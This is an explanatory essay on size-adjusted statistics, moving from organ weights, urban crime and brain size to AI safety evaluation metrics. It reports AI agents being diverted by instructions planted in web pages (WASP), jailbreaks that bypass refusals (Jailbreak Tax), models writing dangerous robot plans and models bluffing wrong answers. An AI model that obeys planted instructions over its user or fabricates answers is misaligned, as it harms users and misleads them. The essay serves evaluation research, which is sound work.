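Oestereicher and colleagues also simulated two groups of ten animals, with average sizes of 35 and 30. They used three rules to generate a second measurement, which can stand for an organ's weight. Under each rule the groups differ only in size, so a good adjustment should find no other difference between them. The averages are as follows.

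| Rule for organ weight | Organ weight, larger group | Organ weight, smaller group | Organ ÷ size, larger group | Organ ÷ size, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 1.5 × size | 82.5 | 75 | 2.36 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 × size | 52.5 | 45 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 80 on average at any size | 80 | 80 | 2.29 | 2.67 |

Dividing works for the proportional rule. Under the rule with an intercept, it reverses the order of the groups, since the larger animals have heavier organs but lower ratios. And when organ weight doesn't depend on size at all, dividing creates a difference between organs that weigh the same. (The paper describes the reversal for size divided by organ, but its own averages produce it only for organ divided by size.)

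The researchers recommend first plotting the two measurements against each other, and using a ratio only if the points follow a straight line through the origin. Otherwise, they advise fitting a model of how the organ changes with size.

### Fitting the relation

The simplest such model treats size as a covariate, a variable whose effect the model estimates alongside the difference between groups:

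Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G

Here G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so b₂ is the difference between the groups at the same size. For the simulated organs with an intercept, where the ratio had reversed the order, the true value of b₂ was zero. Oestereicher and colleagues estimated it as 0.7, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 3.8.

The other common model is allometric scaling, in which a quantity grows as a power of size:

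Y = cXᵏ

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log Y = log c + k log X, so researchers can estimate k as the slope. A ratio works if k is 1, because Y is then proportional to X. If k is less than 1, Y grows more slowly than size. For heart and body weight in the mice, k was about 0.39. At that exponent, a mouse twice as heavy as another should have a heart 31% heavier (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31), which is 34% less heart weight per gram of body weight. The fit combined young and old mice, so the exponent partly reflects ageing.

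A line with an intercept and a power curve can describe the same data. Kaiyala points out that a short stretch of a power curve is almost straight, and that if k is less than 1 the straight stretch points to a positive intercept. Near an average size m, the line a + bX matches a curve with exponent

k = bm / (a + bm)

For Tanner's line this is 22.5/102, or 0.22, so a man who is 1% heavier should pump about 0.2% more blood with each beat. The intercept of 79.5 ml only makes the line fit men of ordinary weight and isn't a prediction for a weight of zero.

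The error from a simple ratio can go in either direction. *Analytical approaches to account for muscle size when evaluating strength* (Chatlaong, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) examined the heaviest weight that 151 people could curl with one arm. Strength grew as muscle thickness to the power 1.31, so dividing by thickness favoured people with thick muscles. Dividing by thickness to the power 1.31 removed the trend. In a survey of 2,848 Americans, leg strength per kilogram of leg muscle was slightly lower in people with more muscle. The paper suggests plotting the ratio against size to see whether a trend remains. It cautions against relying on a significance test for the intercept, because a small sample can miss an intercept large enough to matter.

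They also distinguish between two reasons for using a ratio. A researcher may want to compare people's strength as if their muscles were the same size, in which case any remaining effect of size is an error. Or the researcher may want to know how much force each unit of muscle delivers, often called "muscle quality". This is reasonable to measure, but it can give odd results. People who stop training may lose muscle while keeping their strength, and their muscle quality then goes up only because the denominator has shrunk.

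The basic covariate model works only if size has the same effect in both groups. If the groups don't overlap in size, the comparison relies on extending each group's fitted line to sizes not observed in that group.

Fluid makes injured lungs heavier, so researchers use lung weight to measure lung injury in pigs. *Estimation of normal lung weight index in healthy female domestic pigs* (Fioccola, Nicolardi and colleagues, 2024) fits a curve for expected lung weight to data from healthy pigs. The curve gives 316 g for a 20 kg pig and 381 g for a 40 kg pig. If an injury doubles the lung weight of both pigs, the small pig's lungs weigh 31.6 g per kilogram of body weight and the large pig's 19.1 g, which makes the small pig seem much more badly injured. Dividing by the expected healthy lung weight instead gives 2 for both. The curve may be misleading for pigs outside the range of body weights it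 was fitted to.

The curve covers female pigs of one breed weighing between about 16 and 50 kg. Its formula is

expected lung weight (g) = 26.26 × W × 10^(−0.011W)

where W is body weight in kilograms. The result peaks when W is about 39 and then falls. For an 80 kg pig it gives 277 g, less than for a pig of 20 kg. Anyone who used the curve for large pigs would mistake healthy lungs for badly injured ones.

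### Crime in large and small cities

Many things that people count in cities also seem to follow power laws. Oliveira (2020), in *More crime in cities?*, cites an influential 2007 study by Bettencourt and colleagues, which found that serious crime in the United States grows as population to the power 1.16. If N is the population, then

crime ∝ N^1.16, and crime per head ∝ N^0.16

A city ten times as large as another should then have about 14.5 times as much crime, or about 45% more per head, because 10 to the power 0.16 is about 1.45. So a ranking by crime per head will tend to put large cities near the top even if none of them is unusual for its size.

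A scale-adjusted indicator compares each city with the curve instead. Alves, Mendes and colleagues (2015), in *Scale-adjusted metrics for predicting the evolution of urban indicators*, define it as

D = log Y − (A + β log N)

where Y is the city's count, β is the exponent and A is a constant. D is the city's residual from the fitted curve. For homicides in Brazilian cities in 2010, they estimated A as −5.04 and β as 1.29, using logarithms to base 10. The curve then predicts about 26 homicides in a city of 100,000 people and about 500 in a city of a million.

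Suppose the smaller city had 30 homicides and the larger one 400. The larger city looks more violent by the usual measure, with 40 homicides per 100,000 people against 30. But the smaller city had 17% more homicides than the curve predicts (D = +0.07) and the larger one had 20% fewer (D = −0.10), so adjusting for size reverses the ranking.

Oliveira found the same thing in real data on theft and burglary from 12 countries. The study's adjusted score also accounts for how widely cities of a given size vary. Two Danish municipalities, Aalborg and Solrød, had almost identical theft rates of about 19 per 1,000 people, although Aalborg has more than ten times as many inhabitants. After adjustment, Aalborg was 2.47 standard deviations below the level expected for its size, and Solrød was 2.43 above. Aarhus, another large Danish municipality, was among the 12 highest for thefts per head but only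 about 54th on the adjusted list. In Italy, adjusting for size moved half of the cities by at least 11 places in the theft ranking and replaced about half of the ten worst cities.

Adjusting for size mattered much less for burglary, and half of the Italian cities moved by two places at most. Theft grew faster than population in 9 of the 11 countries with data, but burglary was consistent with simple proportion in 7 of 10 countries, where an ordinary rate per head is adequate. Different crimes can also need different exponents. Yang, Papachristos and Abrams (2017), in *Modeling the origin of urban output scaling laws*, show that the overall exponent of 1.16 for the United States combines robbery, which grows clearly faster than population, with rape, which grows nearly in proportion to it. They argue that crimes which need more partners grow faster because people in big cities meet more potential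 accomplices. Their model also predicts that the relation isn't exactly a power law. Oliveira's results support some caution about assuming one, since the fitted curve was statistically compatible with the theft data in only 5 of the 9 countries where theft grew faster than population.

Oliveira calls the effect of city size that remains in crime rates an "artifactual bias". This is fair if the aim is to judge how well a city controls crime compared with others of its size. But if people in large cities are more likely to be robbed, the extra risk is real, and a family deciding where to live has no reason to adjust for city size.

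A scale-adjusted score can also hide a general trend. Alves and colleagues fitted a new curve for each census year, so the average city's score stays close to zero even if homicides rise everywhere. Homicides per head in their Brazilian cities did rise between 1991 and 2010. Cities that started above the curve moved down towards it, which Alves and colleagues interpret as success, and cities that started below it moved up, which they interpret as failure. Some of this movement is probably chance, because a city with an unusually bad year in 1991 was likely to be closer to the curve later.

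### Brains and bodies

Anatomists faced the problem when they tried to estimate the intelligence of animals from their brains. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than people. Dividing by body weight doesn't help much, since a human brain is about 2% of body weight and, according to *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, a shrew's is 10%. In the late 1960s Harry Jerison therefore proposed the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares a brain with the one expected for a mammal of the same body weight. With both weights in grams, the usual formula is

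EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^(2/3))

For a person who weighs 65 kg and has a 1,350 g brain, the expected brain weight is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or 194 g, and the EQ is 1,350/194, or about 7. A 30 g shrew with a 3 g brain has an EQ of about 2.6.

*A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the human EQ as seven compared with other mammals but three compared with other primates. The brain is the same in both cases, so an EQ means little unless its author names the reference population.

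EQ is based on the idea that a bigger body needs more brain to run it, and that any brain beyond that is available for thinking. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues tested this on primates. They had already found that some species do consistently better than others across many kinds of mental task, and had scored each species for general ability. According to Grand Valley State University, where Deaner worked, they then compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted that score. Overall brain size and the overall size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, predicted it best. *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a news report on the study, concluded that correcting for body size may be a mistake.

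Later researchers mostly agree that EQ is a poor guide to cognitive ability. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* reports a consistent finding that absolute brain size, or the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, predicts primates' abilities better than brain size relative to the body. However, *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that a larger body takes up some processing capacity, so if two species have brains of the same size, the one with the smaller body should have the advantage.

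*A farewell to EQ* proposes a compromise that keeps the correction for body size but makes it much weaker, with an exponent of about 0.27 instead of 2/3. The estimate comes from primate species in which males are much larger than females. The paper assumes that the two sexes are equally intelligent, so the difference in their brain size should show how much extra brain a larger body needs. The weaker correction fits the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

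All of these measures divide brain weight by body weight to some power k, and the choice of k can determine the ranking. For example, in round figures, a 3 kg capuchin monkey might have a 70 g brain and a 120 kg gorilla a 480 g brain.

| Measure | k | Gorilla's score ÷ monkey's score |
|---|---|---|
| Brain weight per gram of body | 1 | 0.17 |
| EQ | 2/3 | 0.59 |
| Correction based on males and females | 0.27 | 2.5 |
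| Absolute brain weight | 0 | 6.9 |

The monkey ranks higher for any k above about 0.52, and the gorilla for any k below it. The gorilla does better in tests of ability, so researchers often use this pair as a counterexample to EQ.

EQ probably goes wrong because it overcorrects for body size. The exponent of 2/3 describes how brain and body size vary together across mammals. If larger species also tend to be cleverer, part of their extra brain supports thinking. Dividing by the full trend then removes that part along with the part needed to run the body, so the trend can be the wrong adjustment even if it fits the data well.

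Removing the effect of body size also leaves little variation to study. *Whatever you want*, a study of why research on primate brains gives inconsistent results, reports that body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primate species. If measurement error made up 3% of the original variation, it would make up at least 30% of the remainder. A residual can also change because the body has changed, even if the brain has not. *Why big brains?* describes evidence that brain size has lagged behind body size in carnivore evolution, so a species whose body had recently grown could have a low EQ even though its brain had not shrunk.

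Different corrections for size can support different theories. Early comparisons suggested that primates evolved intelligence to find food, while later ones suggested that they evolved it to manage social life. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000) pointed out in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition* that the two sets of studies had scaled brains differently, and showed that the choice of method changed the results.

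Yule's question about causes also applies to brain size. If an animal's abilities depend on its total processing capacity, absolute brain size is the right measure, but if running the body uses up part of that capacity, some correction is needed. Biologists can at least test possible corrections against how animals perform. AI researchers who want to divide by capability have the further problem that a score like the one Ren and colleagues computed has no natural zero and is negative for weak models.

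## How can a model's restraint be told apart from its inability?

An evaluator doesn't need a general capability score to find out whether a model held back or simply failed. Conditional rates and matched baselines rely instead on what the model managed to do on the same tasks, or on very similar ones. If a model can do harm only when it is able to act, then

share of cases with completed harm = share in which the model is able to act × share of those in which it does harm

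The left side is an absolute measure. Restraint affects only the last factor, which evaluators rarely observe directly.

### Plans that work and plans that are safe

Suppose someone tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. A plan that puts the knife on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach, whereas putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer achieves the goal safely. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks of this kind. The model is told facts such as where the child is, but not which actions are dangerous. A program then checks the plan step by step to see whether it reaches the goal and whether any step causes danger.

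They gave 1,044 of the harder tasks to 23 models and calculated four figures for each model:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks on which the plan achieves the goal, safely or not.
- Safety (S) is the share on which the plan achieves the goal without causing danger.
- Safety precision (SP) is S/F, the share of working plans that are safe.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share of all plans that avoid danger, whether or not they work.

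To score SI on a plan that doesn't work, the program changes the simulated world so that each action becomes possible, then checks for danger. For example, if the plan has the robot put down a knife it never picked up, the program first puts the knife in the robot's hand.

| Model | F (%) | S (%) | SP (%) | SI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 99.5 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
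| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5 | 21.6 | 41.2 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 51.4 | 19.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 15.9 | 3.3 | 20.5 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best planner, and it produced working but dangerous plans on 28.3% of the tasks. (The paper also gives 28.7%, which includes the 0.4% of tasks on which Gemini's plan failed.) Llama 3.2 3B almost never produced a working plan, so it has one of the lowest counts of working dangerous plans. It also has the lowest safety rate (S), because S counts safe successes.

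By definition, S equals F × SP. Zhang and colleagues found that S is also close to F × SI, with a straight-line fit across the 23 models explaining 99% of the variation in S. Among the 18 open-source models, which have between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility, 12.0 in safety and 4.5 in safety intention. The larger models have higher raw safety rates mainly because more of their plans work, and they are only slightly better at avoiding danger.

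DeepSeek's model shows the same pattern at a fixed size. When it reasons before answering, its safety rate nearly triples, from 19.0% to 56.3%. Feasibility rises by about 48 points, but safety intention rises by only about 10. GPT-5 at high effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all closed models, have safety intentions of 71% to 81%, well above the open-source range of 38% to 57%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, also closed, fall within the open-source range. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but developers publish too little about their training for others to identify which methods.

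Safety intention removes the effect of planning skill, but it still depends on other skills, because a model has to notice a danger before it can avoid it. GPT-5's plans were feasible about equally often for physical dangers, such as burns (99.6%), and for breaches of privacy or social norms (99.2%), but its safety rate was 86.9% for physical dangers and 63.5% for the others. In one plan from the benchmark, a robot interrupts a church service to make a delivery. The model that wrote the plan may well have missed the problem, which is a different fault from noticing it and going ahead.

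A very poor plan can also avoid danger by accident. Under SI's definition, even a plan that did nothing would count as avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the program's result on every one, so such accidents are probably uncommon, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a problem that affects a few plans in a hundred. They also report that SI matched actual safety for working plans in all 110,001 cases. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program has nothing to change in a plan that already works.

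### Security by incompetence

As in DESPITE, the users in *WASP* (2025) mean no harm, but a third party has planted malicious instructions in the web pages that the agent reads. The benchmark has 84 test cases per agent and two attack success rates. The partial rate is the share of cases in which the agent left the user's task and started on the attacker's. The full rate is the share in which it completed the attacker's goal.

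| Agent's model | Diverted | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed, as a share of diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 72 of 84 (86%) | 14 (17%) | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 84 (58%) | 5 (6%) | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 of 84 (54%) | 3 (4%) | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 of 84 (54%) | 0 (0%) | 0% |

The last column is a conditional rate, and it mostly reflects skill. A diverted agent often clicked on the wrong thing or lost its way. On ordinary tasks from the same two websites, with no planted instructions, the agents that the researchers tried completed only 2% to 21%. The researchers call this state of affairs "security by incompetence". GPT-4o mini's perfect record on the full rate is a good example. The same agent finished the user's own task in only 30% of the cases, while o1 finished it in 70%. (The agents did not all run in the same software, so some of the differences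 between rows may not come from the models.)

A low full rate does protect against attacks, but it may not last after an upgrade, like the weak agent's good record in the invented case of two agents. If a successor to o1 were diverted just as often but completed the attacker's goal in 90% of those cases, the full rate would rise from 17% to 77%.

The full rate doesn't have to rise, because developers can also make agents harder to divert. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with those from *WASP* because the attacks were different, but incompetence probably doesn't explain it, given how capable the model is. For agents that can't yet do much, the partial rate gives earlier warning than the full rate.

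### Comparing a model with its unrestricted self

Jailbreaks raise the opposite problem. Suppose an evaluator gets round a model's refusals and the model then gives a poor answer to a dangerous question. The model may not know the answer, or the jailbreak may have damaged its ability to give it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the damage. They needed questions with answers that they could check, and a version of each model that would answer freely, so they took harmless subjects such as school mathematics and made models refuse them. The model before this change is the matched baseline. The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that the jailbreak loses:

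jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

B is the baseline model's accuracy on all the questions. J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered, so the tax doesn't count remaining refusals as errors. If a model got 94% of the questions right at first and 47% of those it answered after a jailbreak, the tax would be 50%.

The measured tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak, and it was no smaller in larger models. Methods that simply reversed the added restriction lowered accuracy little or not at all, so the restriction had not destroyed the models' knowledge. An evaluator who uses a high-tax jailbreak to find out how dangerous a model could be may stop nearly every refusal and still judge the model far less capable than it is.

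Nikolić and colleagues note that AgentHarm found little loss of ability in jailbroken agents but tested only one jailbreak. Results vary across jailbreaks, so a test of one is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

### Harmless twins

Outside evaluators often have no unrestricted version of a model to compare with. They can instead pair each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, as AgentHarm and SafeArena do. Nikolić and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. They reworded the problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them, and then reworded them again to be about unicorns and magic potions, without changing the numbers or answers. They kept a problem only if the model solved the unicorn version, so that neither its difficulty nor its odd wording would explain a later failure. Jailbreaks still reduced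 the model's accuracy by up to 26%.

With paired tasks, the usual conditional rate is

harm rate given ability = pairs in which the agent completed both tasks / pairs in which it completed the harmless twin

This measure equals one minus the adjusted score in *SafeArena*. It excludes tasks that the agent has not shown it can do, so an agent gets no credit for failing at tasks beyond its ability.

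The calculation works well only if success on the harmless twin means that the agent could also have completed the harmful task on that occasion. But an agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An agent with no restraint might have a 30% chance of completing any task, harmful or harmless, on each attempt. It would then complete only about 30% of the harmful tasks whose harmless twins it had completed, so it would appear to hold back about 70% of the time. An equally unrestrained agent with a 95% chance of success would appear to hold back about 5% of the time. The measure therefore still partly reflects capability, which it was meant to exclude. Evaluators can reduce the error by running each harmless twin several times and keeping only the pairs whose twin the agent completes every time.

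Real tasks differ in difficulty, so success on the harmless twin is more informative than in this example. In *SafeArena*, Llama-3.2-90B completed about 8% of the harmless tasks, but when it completed one, it also completed the matching harmful task 66% of the time.

Each harmful task must also be as hard as its harmless twin. In *SafeArena*, Llama completed about 1.3 harmful tasks for every harmless one, and restraint can't raise that ratio above 1. Unless this was chance, the harmful tasks were either easier for Llama or scored more generously. If harmful tasks are easier than their twins, an agent that fails the twin may still be able to do the harmful task, so an evaluator who excludes such cases will discard some that should count.

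### Wrong answers and unknown answers

A hallucination rate takes inability as its condition. It measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, when restraint would mean admitting it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software to 36 models. The models had no search tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if confident. A grading model marked each answer correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The hallucination rate is

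hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Other researchers define "hallucination rate" differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026), for example, divides by the number of answers the model attempted. An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 400 | 900 |
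| Wrong answers | 300 | 60 |
| Not attempted | 300 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 6% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 43% | 6% |

Model B is slightly more likely to bluff when it doesn't know the answer, but this happens so rarely that it gives one fifth as many wrong answers as Model A. Someone who relies on the answers is much better off with B. A developer who wants to know whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge has reason to look at the 50% and 60% rates.

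Something similar happened with real models in November 2025. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5's, but only about 41% of all its answers were wrong. A later news article, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, mistakenly describes the 88% as a share of all answers, which is impossible because the model got more than half of them right.

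By autumn 2026 some models had far lower hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the results page of the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the lowest rates after an October revision of the questions as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The page also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of all questions, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Carbon therefore had a lower error rate than Claude Fable 5.1 both among all questions and among those each model did not answer correctly.

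In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported that the rate on the older questions fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. That is a reduction in wrong answers by either measure. If accuracy doesn't fall, the number of unknown questions doesn't rise, so a lower rate means fewer wrong answers.

A low rate alone is little indication of a model's usefulness. Before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it rarely matters in practice, since even the most cautious of their models attempted 42% of the questions.

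### When the condition selects different cases

All these conditional rates face the same objection. Which cases count depends on each model's own results, so two models' rates can describe quite different sets of tasks. Model B's 60% comes from the 100 questions it could not answer, which are probably among the hardest of the 1,000, while Model A's 50% comes from 600 questions, many of them easier.

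Suppose A also fails on all of B's 100 hard questions. If A gives wrong answers to 70 of them and to 230 of its other 500, then B is more restrained on the questions neither model can answer, because it gives wrong answers to 60% of them and A to 70%. If A instead gives wrong answers to 40 of the hard questions and 260 of the rest, A is more restrained. Both cases fit the published rates of 50% for A and 60% for B. It isn't obvious which case to expect, because a very obscure question may make a model more likely to guess or may make it easier for the model to recognise that it lacks the answer.

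In the DESPITE benchmark, Qwen3-235B with reasoning avoided danger in 56.3% of all its plans (safety intention), but in only 20.5% of the plans that worked (safety precision). These figures imply that about 6% of its danger-free plans worked, compared with about 29% of its dangerous ones. A typical safe plan needs one more action than the dangerous alternative, which gives a weak planner one more chance to make a mistake. Some of the failed plans may also have avoided danger only because they left out essential steps. Zhang and colleagues picked these 1,044 tasks because seven models did badly on them, which may exaggerate the gap between Qwen's two scores. The best planners show no such gap because nearly all their plans work. The difference in caution between GPT-5 and Qwen therefore looks much larger by safety precision (81.4% and 20.5%) than by safety intention (81.4% and 56.3%).

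The usual remedy is to score both models on common items, the cases in which both meet the condition. For hallucination, these are the questions that neither model answered correctly. For harmful tasks, they are the task pairs in which both agents completed the harmless version. The jailbreak tax, for instance, compares a jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered with the baseline model's accuracy on all questions, so the tax will look too small if the jailbreak works mainly on easy questions. Correcting this takes very little work, because the baseline model has already attempted every question and researchers need only recalculate its accuracy on the ones that the jailbroken model answered.

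Restricting a comparison to common items discards a lot of data when the models differ greatly in ability. A and B share only 100 of the 1,000 questions, and a rate of 60% measured on 100 questions has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. In DESPITE, GPT-5 failed on only about five tasks, so it and Qwen both produced working plans for at least 160 tasks. But adding one weak model to a ranking can leave almost no common items. Llama 3 8B produced a working plan for only about four of the 1,044 tasks, so at most four tasks are common to all 23 models.

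The remaining tasks are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones the weakest model could manage. A strong model's most serious failures may occur on tasks that no weak model can attempt. Using common items also doesn't correct for selection within a task. If Qwen's dangerous plan for a task would have worked and its safe plan would have failed, the task enters the comparison only when Qwen chooses the dangerous plan. Safety intention avoids this problem by scoring every plan, but it relies on a simulation of what the failed plans would have done.

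## How can the part of a safety score that comes from capability be removed?

Conditional rates require results for each task, and matched baselines require extra tasks or an unrestricted model. An evaluator who has only one overall score per model can sometimes split it into parts and keep the part that depends least on capability. The evaluator can also predict the score from the model's capability and keep the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Most experience with this kind of prediction comes from image recognition, where researchers have compared hundreds of models.

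### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to doubt an answer. A common overall measure is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = average of (c − A)²

Here c is the model's confidence in the answer it chose, and A is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A fuller version also averages over the options that the model did not choose.)

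To split the score, group the answers by confidence and let p be the share of right answers in a group. For each answer,

(c − A)² = (c − p)² + 2(c − p)(p − A) + (p − A)²

Within a group c − p is the same for every answer, and p − A averages zero because p is the average of A, so the middle term disappears. In the last term, the right answers each contribute (1 − p)² and the wrong ones p², which averages p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or p(1 − p). Over all the groups,

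Brier score = average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the calibration term, and its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The second part, the refinement term, is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so a model that gets nearly everything right has a small refinement term even if its confidence is poorly calibrated.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 95% |
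| Confidence stated for every answer | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Refinement term | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B understates its confidence by 15 points, but B has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. Ranking models by Brier score is therefore close to ranking them by accuracy.

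The Brier score works better for comparing calibration methods on one model. Suppose a developer adjusts Model B so that it states 95% confidence. Its answers stay the same, so the refinement term stays at 0.0475. The Brier score falls from 0.07 to 0.0475, entirely because calibration improved.

Dropping the refinement term discards information, because the term reflects more than accuracy. Suppose Model C is also right 60% of the time, but states 90% confidence for half of its answers and 30% for the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Models A and C both have a calibration error of zero, and only their refinement terms differ (0.24 for A, 0.15 for C). Yet C is more useful, because its users know which answers to check. RMS calibration error is the better measure of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on average, but it doesn't measure whether the model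 can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Errors caused by snow and blur

Image classifiers make more mistakes when a picture is blurred, noisy or full of snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured this with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. If E(s) is a model's error rate at severity s, then for each kind of corruption

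corruption error = Σ E(s) / Σ E_AlexNet(s)

A model can do well on this measure just by being accurate on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much the errors increase:

relative corruption error = Σ (E(s) − E(clean)) / Σ (E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(clean))

On clean pictures, AlexNet was wrong 43.5% of the time and the newer ResNet-50 23.9%. ResNet-50's average corruption error was 76.7%, so it made about a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures. Its average relative corruption error was 105.0%, so corruption added slightly more errors to its total than to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness was progress in accuracy. Some designs did better than ResNet-50 on both measures. DenseNet-121, for example, had a corruption error of 73.4% and a relative corruption error of 92.8%, although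 it was slightly less accurate on clean pictures, with 25.6% errors.

Subtracting the clean error does not fully remove the effect of capability. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted pictures, so its relative corruption error is zero, which looks like perfect robustness. AlexNet has a milder form of the same advantage, because it has less accuracy to lose. If a corruption raises AlexNet's error rate to 77% and ResNet-50's to 59%, which are roughly the published averages, AlexNet loses 33.5 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 35.1, so AlexNet appears more robust. Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 keeps 54% of its original 76.1% accuracy, while AlexNet keeps only 41% of its original 56.5%.

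Absolute and relative scores can still conflict. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tests how well models estimate quantities such as heart rate from sensor data when sensor failures are simulated. On heart rate, a model called M-TCN deteriorated faster than its rivals in relative terms, but it was so much more accurate to begin with that it still had the lowest error under most failures. Another model, trained to withstand disturbances, had a worse absolute score than the ordinary version because it had become less accurate on clean data, but its relative score was the second best of all the models. Someone who needs heart rate readings from unreliable sensors should choose M-TCN. The relative score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the special training made the model less sensitive to failures.

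### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, replaced the single reference model with a trend fitted to many models. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including new sets of photographs that researchers had collected separately from the original test. For 78 standard models, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on a new set called ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the prediction:

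effective robustness = accuracy under changed conditions − β(standard accuracy)

where β is the accuracy that the trend predicts. Taori and colleagues fitted the trend as a straight line on the logit scale, which means

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The fraction x/(1 − x) is the odds of a right answer, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The fit gives w and b. If w is 1 and b is −ln 2, for example, the changed conditions halve every standard model's odds. The table applies this invented trend to two models that Taori and colleagues use as an illustration.

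| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Odds on the standard test | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Predicted odds under changed conditions | 2 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Predicted accuracy | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Actual accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +8.3 points | −5.8 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate under the changed conditions, but Model A is the more robust for its standard accuracy.

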